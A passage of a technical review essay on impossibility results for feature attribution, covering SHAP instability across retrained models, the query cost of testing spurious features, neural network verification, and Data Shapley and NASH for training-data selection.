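For example, a bank's data might contain both annual income and monthly income, rescaled so that the two are always equal. One training run might produce a model that uses only annual income, and the next a model that uses only monthly income. Both models make the same predictions for every real applicant. SHAP gives a score of zero to whichever feature the model ignores, so no single ranking of the two features is faithful to both models.

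The researchers checked this proof in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal argument, and it assumes only the Rashomon property. That is reassuring but not surprising, since the theorem is little more than the observation that one ranking can't agree with two models that disagree. Its practical importance depends on whether real training produces such models.

Correlation alone doesn't guarantee the Rashomon property. In data on 32,581 loans from the company Lending Club, the paper found three pairs of features with correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but the order of importance within each pair stayed the same across training runs. In each pair, one feature was clearly more important than the other. The paper's argument that the property is inevitable assumes that the features are interchangeable in the data and that training treats them alike.

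The paper also derives how lopsided the scores become, and this requires many more assumptions. For gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, the importance of the feature used first, divided by that of a correlated partner, is supposed to be

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is their correlation. The derivation takes as axioms that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it, that any feature in the group can come first, and that the split counts follow particular formulas. For $T$ trees, these formulas give $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits to the first feature and $(1-\rho^2)\,T/(2-\rho^2)$ to each of the others, and dividing one by the other produces the ratio.

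Lean verifies that the ratio follows from the axioms, but not that real trees obey them. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.26, but the ratios of split counts in the paper's experiments ranged from 1.30 to 2.49, depending on tree depth. At a correlation of 0.3, the formula predicts 1.10, and the measured ratios ranged from 1.19 to 2.23. The paper fairly describes its quantitative bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. The formal check also exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms.

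To see how common unstable rankings are, the researchers trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10% of its models (at least 3 of the 20) ranked at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in the opposite order from the majority. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable.

The paper's introduction describes this figure as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes. But the survey's measure is broader, since a swap between the 30th and 31st features would also count. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could swap. Among datasets with fewer than 20 features, 35% were unstable, compared with 93% of those with 20 or more.

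The 68% figure is also not clearly the conservative lower bound that the paper calls it. A pair whose order reverses in 5% of all possible models still has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they behaved independently, it would count as unstable in the survey about 79% of the time. The 68% figure is good evidence that some reversals are common, but it doesn't show how often they would mislead anyone.

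A simulation in the same paper trained 25 models on 10,000 synthetic loan applications with five correlated income features. For 43% of the rejected applicants, the top reason for rejection depended on which model was used.

The proposed remedy is to train several models, average each feature's importance over them, and report a tie when the averages are too close to call. This gives up completeness. If $\Delta$ is the true difference between two features' average importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model, then averaging over $M$ models leaves a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. Keeping the chance of a wrong order at 5% or less takes about

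$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. When $\Delta$ is zero, no number of models is enough, and a tie is the right answer.

In simulated data, averaging over 25 models reduced reversals within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%. For the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset, where $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, the formula requires about 120 models, and reversals still occurred 30% of the time with 25 models. These results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that 25 models bring reversals below 1%.

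Averaging also changes what the scores describe. If the bank has deployed the model that uses only annual income, a tie between annual and monthly income is wrong for that model, although it correctly describes what training tends to produce. An auditor of the deployed model needs that model's own scores, but the average is more useful to a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict a disease.

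### How the conflicts compare

A method that avoids one of these conflicts can still face the others. The gradient isn't complete, so the random-guessing theorem doesn't cover it, and it can stay constant on each linear piece of the model. But it can still switch abruptly between opposite recommendations, approximate the model poorly farther from the input, and change when the model is retrained. Averaging signed SHAP scores over many models makes them more stable, but the result is the SHAP scores of the average model, to which the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies.

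| Result | What is held fixed | What conflicts | What gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilodeau and colleagues | The input, the baseline and the question, while the model varies over a rich class | Completeness and linearity together, against inferring local behaviour better than by guessing | Completeness, linearity or the richness of the model class |
| Srinivas and Fleuret | The model and one of its linear pieces, while the input varies | Recovering the output from the scores, against constant scores on the piece | The limit of one score per feature, by adding scores for biases |
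| Fokkema and colleagues | The model and the distance a user can move, while the input varies | Pointing to valid recourse, against continuity | The limit of one attribution per input, by returning a set |
| Han and colleagues | The model, the input and the explanation, while the neighbourhood varies | A good fit in one neighbourhood, against a good fit in every other | The claim to hold everywhere, by naming the neighbourhood |
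| *The Attribution Impossibility* | The data and the training procedure, while the random seed varies | Faithfulness to each model, stability and a ranking without ties | The ranking without ties, by averaging over models |

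## How many model queries does a direct answer take?

Despite these conflicts, a user can still ignore the scores and run the model. An applicant who wants to know how a higher income would change their predicted risk can enter one and read the result. The random-guessing theorem doesn't cover such queries, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove a positive result about them. If the model's output can't change too fast, a simple test that queries the model can detect spurious features as reliably as the user likes.

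Querying the model directly can even take fewer model evaluations than computing attribution scores. In the paper's experiments on tabular data, explaining one input with SHAP took up to 50,000 evaluations, from 100 baseline inputs and 500 samples of feature sets. Finding the right answers meant evaluating the model at 20 values of each feature, or about 200 evaluations for a dataset with ten features. Checking 20 values doesn't guarantee a correct answer, however, because the output could change between two of them.

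### One feature

Suppose the radiologist asks whether darkening one pixel of the watermark by up to $\delta$ could change the predicted probability of pneumonia by at least $\varepsilon$. Let $c(u)$ be the size of the change in that probability when the pixel darkens by $u$. The null hypothesis is that $c(u)$ is zero for every $u$ up to $\delta$, and the alternative is that $c(u)$ is at least $\varepsilon$ for some such $u$. The test draws $n$ random values of $u$ between 0 and $\delta$ and rejects the null hypothesis if $c(u) > 0$ for any of them.

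The paper's main text describes a slightly different test, which rejects only if a sampled value exceeds $\varepsilon$. That version doesn't work, because if $c$ peaks at exactly $\varepsilon$, no sample can exceed $\varepsilon$ and the sensitivity is zero however many draws the radiologist makes. The formal version in the appendix uses a threshold of zero. Its specificity is 1 because a model that ignores the pixel never produces a change.

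The sensitivity depends on the Lipschitz constant $L$. If $c$ reaches $\varepsilon$ at some point $u^*$, then

$$c(u) \ge \varepsilon - L\,|u - u^*|$$

which is positive whenever $u$ is less than $\varepsilon/L$ away from $u^*$. Any draw from this interval, which has length $2\varepsilon/L$, reveals the change. A single draw lands in it with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, and all $n$ draws have to miss it for the test to fail. This gives Theorem 5.1:

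$$\mathrm{Spec} = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

The formula is wrong when $c$ is highest at the edge, $u = \delta$, because half of the interval then lies beyond $\delta$, where the test never samples. The probability per draw is then only $\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, and because sensitivity is a worst case, the formula should use this smaller value. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.04$, the printed formula gives an impossible probability of 1.6, whereas the correct value is 0.8.

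With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ instead, the corrected probability is 0.2 per draw, and the radiologist needs 11 draws to reach 90% sensitivity, compared with 5 under the printed formula.

Choosing the values deliberately is better than drawing them at random. With three queries at one sixth, one half and five sixths of the range, no point is more than 0.0084 from the nearest query, which is less than $\varepsilon/L = 0.01$. A change of 0.01 anywhere in the range therefore appears in at least one of the three answers as a change of at least 0.0016, so the test is always right. This margin is useful because rounding might change an output's last digits even if the model ignores the pixel. The radiologist could disregard changes below 0.001 without missing a change of 0.01.

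All of this depends on knowing $L$. Without it, the model could still spike between two of the queries even if all three answers show no change, and adding more queries would only limit how wide the spike could be. *Prequential E-Values for Selected-GP Near-Optimality Certificates* (2026) proves a similar result for optimisation, that no finite set of queries can certify that the best point found is close to the best overall without a bound on smoothness. A Lipschitz bound does make direct queries conclusive, although it didn't make SHAP scores reliable when the baseline was far away.

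### Ten features

Theorem D.1 applies the same argument to $p$ features that vary together. $L$ now limits how much the output can change per unit of the largest change in any single feature. The inputs that reveal a peak form a box with sides of length $2\varepsilon/L$, and a draw has to fall within the box in every feature at once. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore put the probability per draw at $(2\varepsilon/(L\delta))^p$. If the peak lies in a corner of the region, though, the edges cut every side of the box in half, and the probability is

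$$q = \Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^p$$

The theorem also lets the user reject with some fixed probability $\tau$ when no draw shows a change. With the corrected $q$, it becomes

$$\mathrm{Spec} = 1-\tau, \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = 1 - (1-\tau)(1-q)^n$$

The two add up to more than 1 for every $\tau$ below 1, so the test does slightly better than random guessing after a single query. The advantage is largest at $\tau = 0$.

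The paper's example is a watermark of ten pixels, with $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a target sensitivity of 90%. Bilodeau and colleagues report that roughly 20,000 model evaluations are enough. They don't make the edge correction, which changes the answer a great deal. The required number of draws is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{2.30}{q}$$

The published formula has $q = 0.4^{10} \approx 0.000105$, which gives about 22,000 draws. The corrected formula has $q = 0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001$, which gives about 22.5 million. The corrected $q$ is smaller by a factor of $2^{10} = 1024$ because the probability is halved for each of the ten features.

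A grid avoids most of these queries. Three values for each of the ten features make $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations, and at least one of them falls inside the box around any possible peak.

| Method | Sensitivity | Queries for one feature | Queries for ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws, published formula | 90% | 5 | about 22,000 |
| Random draws, corrected formula | 90% | 11 | about 22.5 million |
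| Evenly spaced grid | 100% | 3 | 59,049 |

These numbers are for pixels that can only get darker. If they can also get brighter, the range doubles, an even grid needs six values per feature, and the total for ten features rises to about 60 million.

### No test avoids the exponential growth

Theorem D.2 gives a lower bound on the number of queries for any test. Divide the region into boxes with sides of length $2\varepsilon/L$. In the example, two boxes fit along each feature, which makes $2^{10} = 1024$ boxes in total. For each box, imagine a model whose output changes by $\varepsilon$ at the centre of the box and not at all outside it. Until a query lands in that box, the model gives exactly the same answers as one that ignores the pixels. With $n$ queries, there is always some box that the test hits with probability at most $n/1024$. In general,

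$$\mathrm{Spec} + \mathrm{Sens} \;\le\; 1 + n\,\Big\lfloor \frac{L\delta}{2\varepsilon} \Big\rfloor^{-p}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. A specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.9 therefore require at least $0.9 \times 1024$, or about 920, queries. Choosing each query in light of the earlier answers doesn't help, because those answers are all the same until a query hits the right box. Asking for the gradient at each point doesn't help either, since it is zero everywhere outside the box.

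A better arrangement of the boxes closes the gap between 920 and 59,049. The possible peaks are placed at a darkening of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 in each pixel. The edge of the region cuts off half of the last box, but the model can still peak there. This gives $3^{10}$ boxes that don't overlap, so by the same argument a sensitivity of 90% takes at least 53,000 queries. Certainty takes all 59,049, so no test can be certain with fewer queries than the grid in this example. Bilodeau and colleagues describe their random test as nearly optimal, but after the edge correction it needs several hundred times as many queries as the grid.

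Each additional feature triples the size of the grid. The number of queries has 96 digits for the 200-pixel watermark and 375 digits for a whole image of 784 pixels. Overestimating $L$ also increases the number of queries. If the radiologist can only guarantee that $L$ is at most 10, the grid needs 26 values per feature, which means about 141 trillion queries for ten pixels.

A model that ignores the watermark takes the most queries to clear. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, study how many queries it takes to find a function's maximum and certify it to within $\varepsilon$. Where the function is far below its maximum, a few queries rule out a large area. A constant function has no such areas, so excluding a hidden bump essentially requires searching a full grid. If a model relies heavily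 on the watermark, the first query may reveal it, and the radiologist can stop there.

### Questions that need fewer queries

*Every Call is Precious* (2025), a paper on optimisation when $L$ is unknown, objects that worst-case bounds of this kind often rest on functions with little practical relevance, which are flat almost everywhere except for a spike. The objection is reasonable for ordinary networks, but not when a company is hiding something in its model. In either case, the radiologist can often ask a narrower question.

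She may only care about the watermark fading as a whole. In that case, all 200 pixels darken by the same amount, so a single number describes the change, and three queries are enough to answer her question with the same $L$.

The number of queries also falls sharply if the model has no interactions. Such a model is a sum of one-feature functions, and $L$ is the sum of the limits $L_j$ for the individual features. If the output changes by $\varepsilon$ somewhere, at least one feature must contribute at least $(\varepsilon/L)\,L_j$ to the change, because otherwise the contributions would add up to less than $\varepsilon$. That feature's contribution is nonzero everywhere within $\varepsilon/L$ of this point, so testing each feature separately at three values is enough. Ten pixels take 30 queries, and 200 pixels take 600. The models in the proof of the random-guessing theorem have this form,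 so a few queries can answer a question about them that no complete and linear attribution can. Interactions cause the exponential growth in the number of queries, as in a model that reacts only when many pixels darken together.

Another option is to ask how often the output changes, instead of whether it ever does. If it changes in at least 1% of the region, 230 random draws have at least a 90% chance of finding a change, whatever the number of features or the value of $L$. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) uses the same reasoning for an auditor who compares random pairs of inputs that differ in only one feature. It also shows how knowing the model class can reduce the number of queries. For a linear classifier, one query is enough if the provider returns the nearest input that would get a different decision, because the direction to that input shows which features have zero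 weight.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use such sampling to certify explanations that select the most important features. They keep the selected features, hide the rest, add back a few hidden features at random, and check whether the prediction stays the same. If it does in all 230 trials, one can be 90% confident that at most 1% of such additions would change it. The paper calls this certifying "hard stability", which it defines as no addition changing the prediction. The certificate is weaker than that, and it would almost certainly miss the spike in the corner of the ten-pixel example.

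*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) looks for the few features that best determine a classifier's decisions on average over all inputs. Its bound on the number of queries grows only slightly faster than the number of features. But the bound also includes a factor of the accuracy threshold to the power of −6, so a threshold of 0.1 multiplies it by a million.

Language models are harder to test because they can give different answers to the same prompt. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) replaces one token at a time with similar ones, samples many answers to the original and altered prompts, and tests whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. However, changing tokens one at a time can miss effects that appear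 only when several tokens change together, just as testing single pixels can miss a watermark.

### Looking inside the model

A tester who has the network's weights can use a verification program, which calculates bounds on the output over a whole region instead of querying one input at a time. In the simplest version, if the input to a ReLU lies between −1 and 2 throughout the region, its output lies between 0 and 2. The program passes such bounds from layer to layer, and if the final bounds are too wide, it splits the region and tries again. It may prove that the output never changes by $\varepsilon$, find an input for which it does, or run out of time.

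α,β-CROWN, which combines a more refined version of these limits with splitting, took first place in the 2026 verification competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. Checking that a network's decision stays the same while some features vary is NP-hard in general, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes, so no known method is fast on every network. The same paper reports rapid progress in practice.

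Reliable values of $L$ usually come from the weights as well. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a guaranteed but typically loose bound on $L$, while estimates from sampled gradients are tighter but not guaranteed. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes guaranteed bounds that become tighter as the region shrinks. Someone who can calculate $L$ can therefore often run a verifier, and may not need the grid. The grid is more useful to an outside auditor if the provider keeps the weights secret but certifies $L$.

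Decision trees have no finite $L$, because their output jumps at each threshold. But the output is constant between thresholds, so someone who can read the trees needs only one query per interval to settle a question about a single feature. Determining whether a feature matters for any input at all is much harder. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) estimated how many of an ensemble's regions are sensitive to chosen features, with guaranteed error bounds. They tested their program on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees.

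Loan applicants often can't query the bank's model and have to rely on the decisions and explanations that other customers received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the amount of data needed to audit local explanations grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of customers each explanation covers. If each explanation covers one customer in 10,000, an audit needs data on the order of 10,000 customers, even for questions that the bank could answer with three queries.

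## How can an attribution be designed for a particular task?

An applicant who can't query the bank's model depends on what the bank chooses to report. The bank can query the model freely, so it could report numbers that answer the applicant's question instead of SHAP scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely, then looking for a method that optimises it directly. They argue that completeness makes the scores add up to a total that often has little to do with the question.

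### Scores that answer the question by construction

A suitable score for recourse is easy to write down. To grade SHAP in their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues took each network's average output over the upper half of the window and subtracted its average over the lower half. This difference is a feature attribution. For incomes between 35 and 45 thousand dollars, the difference is −0.05 for the linear loan model and +0.05 for the kinked one, although SHAP gives both models +0.10. It has the right sign for every model that rises or falls throughout the window. The theorem doesn't apply to this attribution because it isn't complete.

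SHAP also works for this question if the baseline matches it, as does the applicant's own record with the income changed to 45 thousand dollars. Only income differs, so it gets the whole difference in output, which is +0.05 for the linear model and −0.05 for the kinked one. A positive score now means that earning 5 thousand dollars more would lower the predicted risk. The theorem does not apply because it requires a baseline outside the window, and this one lies on the window's edge.

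Attributions are harder to interpret when the baseline changes several features at once. Suppose an applicant's predicted risk falls from 0.20 to 0.10 only if they both earn more and repay a loan. If the baseline includes both changes, SHAP gives each one a score of 0.05. The scores correctly add up to the 0.10 difference, but either change alone would leave the risk at 0.20.

For images, Bilodeau and colleagues point to methods that hide parts of a picture and observe the output, and that have done better than SHAP and integrated gradients on many tasks. In a 2017 method by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, the task is to find a small region whose blurring changes the prediction. In simplified form, the method looks for a mask $m$ that minimises

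$$f(x_m) + \lambda\, A(m)$$

The mask sets how much to blur each pixel, $x_m$ is the blurred image, $A(m)$ is the total amount of blur, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for blurring one pixel. The search starts from some mask and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that lowers this sum.

Suppose the pneumonia model's output drops from 0.70 to 0.20 once the mask blurs at least 101 of the watermark's 200 pixels, and let $\lambda$ be 0.001. The objective, which is the output plus $\lambda$ times the number of blurred pixels, is 0.70 with no blurring, 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 with all 200 pixels blurred, and 0.301 with just 101 blurred. The best mask therefore covers about half of the watermark, and which half is arbitrary. It still reveals that the model depends on the watermark, which testing one pixel at a time would miss.

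The radiologist can check a successful mask by running the model on the blurred image and seeing the output drop. A failed search doesn't prove that no such mask exists. If the output doesn't change until the 101st pixel is blurred, the slope is zero before then, so the search has nothing to guide it and may never find the watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues note that nobody has established mathematically when methods of this kind are reliable.

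### Data Shapley can select no better than chance

Data valuation, which scores a model's training examples instead of its input features, is the field where researchers have gone furthest in using an impossibility theorem to redesign a score. The standard method, Data Shapley (2019), applies the Shapley rule with training examples as the players. The payoff $v(S)$ is usually the validation accuracy of a model trained on the subset $S$.

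One common task is to choose the best $k$ examples for training, usually by taking the $k$ with the highest scores. Some studies found that this clearly beats choosing at random, and others found no advantage.

Wang and colleagues explain the failures with the framework of Bilodeau and colleagues. The null hypothesis is that one subset is at least as good as another, $v(S_1) \ge v(S_2)$, and the alternative is that it is worse. They prove that if $v$ can be any function, every test that sees only the Shapley values satisfies

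$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) + \mathrm{Sens}(h) \le 1$$

Their example has three clients and a validation set drawn equally from three sources, A, B and C. In the first world, each client has training data from a different source. In the second, clients 1 and 2 each have training data from both A and B, and client 3 has training data from C.

| Clients used for training | Accuracy, first world | Accuracy, second world |
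|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both worlds. But clients 1 and 2 are as good a pair as clients 1 and 3 in the first world and a worse one in the second, so no test using only these scores can determine whether the two pairs are equally good.

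The two columns differ by 1/3 for every subset that contains exactly one of clients 1 and 2, and are equal for the rest. This difference can't affect the scores, because client 1 gains an extra 1/3 when it joins before client 2 and loses the same amount when it joins after, so the average change is zero. The general proof adds multiples of such functions to get either result from the comparison.

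The proof needs at least three training examples and excludes comparisons with the empty set or the full set. With only two examples, the difference between their scores equals the difference between their accuracies. The proof also allows arbitrarily large multiples, although an accuracy must lie between 0 and 1. But small multiples are enough if every nonempty subset starts with an accuracy of 1/2.

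Wang and colleagues extend the result to other scores, including leave-one-out, which measures the effect of removing one example from the full training set. Leave-one-out scores aren't complete, so giving up completeness doesn't solve the problem. A set of 20 training examples has more than a million nonempty subsets, too many for 20 scores to describe.

### When the highest scores do pick the best data

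Wang and colleagues then ask which payoffs make the usual rule work. They prove that it is optimal for every $k$ if the payoff has the form

$$v(S) = g\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i\in S} w_i\Big)$$

where each example $i$ has a fixed weight $w_i$ and $g$ is an increasing function. If example $i$ has a higher weight than example $j$, adding $i$ to any subset is at least as good as adding $j$. Its Shapley value is then at least as high too, and the $k$ examples with the highest weights form the best subset.

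For example, in a kernel classifier, each training example votes on a new case, with a weight that depends on how similar the two are. Whether the classifier gets one validation case right depends only on the sum of the votes, so the payoff for that case has the required form, but accuracy over many validation cases generally doesn't.

A mixture of clean and bad data is also favourable. If replacing a bad example with a clean one never hurts, and exactly $k$ examples are clean, choosing the $k$ highest-scoring examples is optimal. The experiments fit this. With logistic regression on clean data, Data Shapley did about as well as the average random subset and much worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. After the researchers flipped many labels, it roughly matched or beat the best random subset.

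To predict whether Data Shapley will work on a new dataset, Wang and colleagues fit a function of the favourable form to the accuracies already computed for the scores. They tried this on 200 noisy versions of each dataset. Data Shapley tended to select data well when the fit was good, but its results varied widely when the fit was poor. They are less confident about comparing datasets from different fields.

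They also bound the fitting error by a measure of consistency, but the bound is too weak to be useful. Take a random subset $S$ and switch each example in or out with probability $(1-\rho)/2$ to get $S'$. If $c_\rho$ is the correlation between $v(S)$ and $v(S')$, the best fit leaves at most a share

$$\frac{1-c_\rho}{1-\rho^2}$$

of the variance unexplained. Since $c_\rho$ can never exceed $\rho$, this share is always more than one half, even when the payoff is a plain sum of weights and the fit is perfect. A tighter bound is $(\rho - c_\rho)/(\rho(1-\rho))$. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $c_\rho = 0.45$, it gives 0.20 instead of 0.73.

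### NASH scores each validation case separately

In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) trace Data Shapley's failures to two causes: a single score doesn't show which validation cases a training example helps with, and adding up scores ignores overlap between examples. They use this diagnosis to design a new method, NASH.

A 2025 result by Chi and colleagues shows how much overlap between training examples can matter when payoffs have diminishing returns. If an example's contribution shrinks by at most a fraction $c$ as the training set grows, the top-scoring subset achieves at least $(1-c)^2$ of the best possible payoff. That guarantees 81% for $c = 0.1$ but only 25% for $c = 0.5$.

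NASH computes a separate Shapley value for each pair of a training example and a validation case. This takes no extra training runs, since accuracy is the average of the results on single cases. In the three-client example, the separate scores distinguish the two worlds. In the first, each client scores 1 on its own source and 0 on the others. In the second, clients 1 and 2 each score 1/2 on both A and B and 0 on C, while client 3 scores 1 on C and 0 on A and B.

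Averaging these scores over the validation cases would give back ordinary Data Shapley. NASH instead chooses the subset $M$ that maximises

$$-\sum_{u} \exp\big(-\lambda\, s_u(M)\big)$$

where $s_u(M)$ is the sum of the selected examples' scores on validation case $u$, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. Each term rises steeply at first and then levels off, so the method gains little from more data on a case that the selection already covers.

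In the second world, clients 1 and 2 together have sums of 1, 1 and 0 on the three sources, and clients 1 and 3 have sums of 1/2, 1/2 and 1. The second pair scores higher by $(1-e^{-\lambda/2})^2$, which is positive for every $\lambda$. NASH therefore selects a pair with full accuracy, whereas ordinary Data Shapley produces a three-way tie.

NASH builds its selection greedily, always adding the example that raises the objective most. If no score is negative, the selection reaches at least 63% of the objective's maximum. Harmful examples have negative scores, so the guarantee doesn't hold when they are present, but Tian and colleagues found that the objective behaved much better once they removed the lowest-scoring 20% of the data. Selecting 10,000 of 20,000 examples took 53 seconds, excluding the time to compute the scores.

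The theory behind the separate scores is less solid because it assumes that a training example never helps on a validation case when added to one training subset and hurts on the same case when added to another. In one dataset, the median rate of violations per training example was 0.025%. That is more significant than it sounds, because adding one example to a training set rarely changes a prediction at all. With 200 training examples, the average score on a correctly predicted case was only 0.5%.

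Even if the assumption holds, the scores can be uninformative. Suppose a model recognises an object only if its training data include at least one of two front views and at least one of two side views. Each of the four views then has a score of 1/4. The scores of any two views sum to 1/2, but only four of the six possible pairs enable the model to recognise the object.

Tian and colleagues bound the probability that a threshold on the sum predicts the wrong result. Their proof treats the selected examples as independent after conditioning on the outcome, but this conditioning generally makes them dependent. For one of their examples, which selects 400 of 2,000 items, the printed formula gives an error of about 0.5, not the 0.004 they report. The formula gives a small error when the individual scores are about a quarter as large.

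The case for NASH therefore rests on its experiments, which are encouraging. In the main tests, it beat random selection and Data Shapley at every selection size, on small tabular datasets and in fine-tuning the language models BERT and Llama-2-7B. It also did better than Data Shapley when some labels were wrong. The charts plot validation accuracy, which NASH selects data to maximise, so they don't show how much of the gain would carry over to new data.

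### Building an attribution from simple functions

NASH is designed for one task, while *Feature Attribution from First Principles* offers a general method for designing attributions to input features. The method drops the completeness requirement but keeps linearity for combinations of whole models, and it requires the scores to change continuously with the model.

The construction starts from indicator functions, which return 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside it. The designer decides what each feature should score for every box. A continuous model is approximately a sum of many small boxes, each multiplied by the model's output there, so these choices determine the scores of the whole model:

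$$\Phi(f,x)_j = \int f(y)\, d\mu_{j,x}(y)$$

Here $\mu_{j,x}$ assigns a weight, which may be negative, to each region of the input space. So designing an attribution means choosing which of the model's outputs to use and how much weight to give each.

With two features between 0 and 1, one choice gives feature 1 a score equal to the box's width in feature 2 if feature 1's actual value lies within the box's range for that feature. The score depends on this width because a condition on feature 1 matters more when the condition on feature 2 is easy to meet. Summing over the boxes gives the partial dependence, which is the average output with feature 1 held at its actual value. For $2x_1 + x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), features 1 and 2 score 2.5 and 1.5, which sum to 4, although the output is 3.

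Dropping completeness in this way doesn't avoid the problem in the random-guessing theorem. For a model that uses one feature, partial dependence depends only on the output at the feature's actual value and the average output. A model whose output rises with the feature and one whose output falls can have the same values for both, just as they can have the same SHAP score.

The weights have to match the question. For example, the recourse score described earlier puts positive weight on the upper half of the window and negative weight on the lower half, and keeps the other features at their actual values. It fits the framework and always gives the right direction for models that either rise throughout the window or fall throughout it.

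No choice of weights does the same for spurious features in a rich model class. Suppose there are $p$ scores and $p+1$ small bumps at different places in the feature's window, away from its actual value. Each bump has a list of $p$ scores, and $p+1$ such lists are always linearly dependent, so some nonzero combination of the bumps scores zero on every feature. We can scale this combination to change the output by $\varepsilon$ and add it to a model that ignores the feature. The scores stay the same, so they can't be used to detect the change.

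This argument applies to every method that is linear for combinations of whole models, including the gradient, unless a limit on curvature rules out the bumps. A score that detects whether the output changes anywhere must be nonlinear, such as the largest change found by a search.

The framework also allows a designer to optimise the weights for an evaluation metric. The paper works this out for recall on a linear model $f(x) = w\cdot x$, when the same scores apply to all inputs. A feature is important if its weight exceeds some threshold in size, and recall is the share of important features whose scores are at least $\alpha$ in size. If the weights in $\mu_j$ are positive and sum to 1, the score of feature $j$ is the model's output at their centre of mass $m_j$. Recall is therefore perfect exactly when

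$$|w\cdot m_j| \ge \alpha$$

for every important feature.

An attribution can easily meet this condition without explaining the model. Let the model be $3x_1 + 0.1x_2$, let only $x_1$ count as important, and let $\alpha = 1$. If all the weight for both features lies at (1, 1), both get a score of 3.1 and recall is perfect, but the scores don't show which feature matters. Precision, the share of high-scoring features that are important, would reveal this failure. Putting the weight at (1, 0) for the first feature and at (0, 1) for the second gives scores of 3 and 0.1, which do well on both metrics. The paper acknowledges that the metric requires knowing the important features in advance, which a user with a real network usually doesn't.

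### Measuring the value of an explanation by the decision

A more demanding standard requires the explanation to improve a decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines an explanation's value as the expected improvement it makes possible on a specified decision task.

For example, suppose 10 of every 100 pneumonia models rely on a watermark. Retraining a model costs 1 unit and always fixes the problem, while deploying a flawed model costs more. An attribution method flags 80% of the flawed models and 30% of the sound ones. The table shows the radiologist's lowest expected cost with and without the flag:

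| Cost of deploying a flawed model | Without the flag | With the flag | Value of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

In the first row, the flag lets her retrain only the flagged models instead of all of them. In the last row, a flawed model does so little harm that she should deploy even the flagged models, so the flag is worthless to her. The flag would also be worthless, however much harm a flawed model did, if the method flagged flawed and sound models equally often. This is the average-case version of random guessing, so it requires an estimate of how common flawed models are.

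Guo and colleagues define three measures of value. The first is the largest improvement that any user could achieve with the explanation, which is 0.25 in the first row of the table. The second is only what the explanation could add to the decisions people already make, which is zero if the radiologist can already identify flawed models from the hospital's records. The third is the actual effect of showing people the explanation, which one could measure by showing it to a random half of them. This effect can be negative if people trust a misleading score.

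Comparing the theoretical maximum with the actual effect helps to locate a failure. If the maximum is near zero, training people to read the scores will not help, and the method needs replacing. If the maximum is high but the actual effect is low, the problem is how people use the scores.

### What if nobody knows the task in advance?

Designing for a task is difficult mainly because an explanation often has several users. A bank may write one explanation of a loan decision that the applicant uses to plan, a loan officer uses to compare customers, and a regulator uses to look for discrimination. A developer who is debugging a model may not know what to look for. Sometimes a broader task is still precise enough to design for. For example, a radiologist can ask for any small region whose removal changes the diagnosis without already suspecting the watermark.

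Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, such as the baseline and how the method represents missing features. The checklist is useful when nobody can name the task, because later readers can work out what the scores compare. But the applicant can't learn what a higher income would do from even a fully documented SHAP score.

A score designed for one task can also mislead people who use it for another. Under the kinked loan model, earning 5 thousand dollars more raises the predicted risk by 0.05, but earning 10 thousand more lowers it by 0.10. An applicant who could get the larger raise would be wrong to turn it down because of a score designed for the smaller one, so the bank should report the size of the change along with the score. Similarly, in data selection, Tian and colleagues found that scores that emphasise an example's effect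 on small training sets tend to work well for selecting a few examples, while those that emphasise its effect on large sets can do badly even with NASH.

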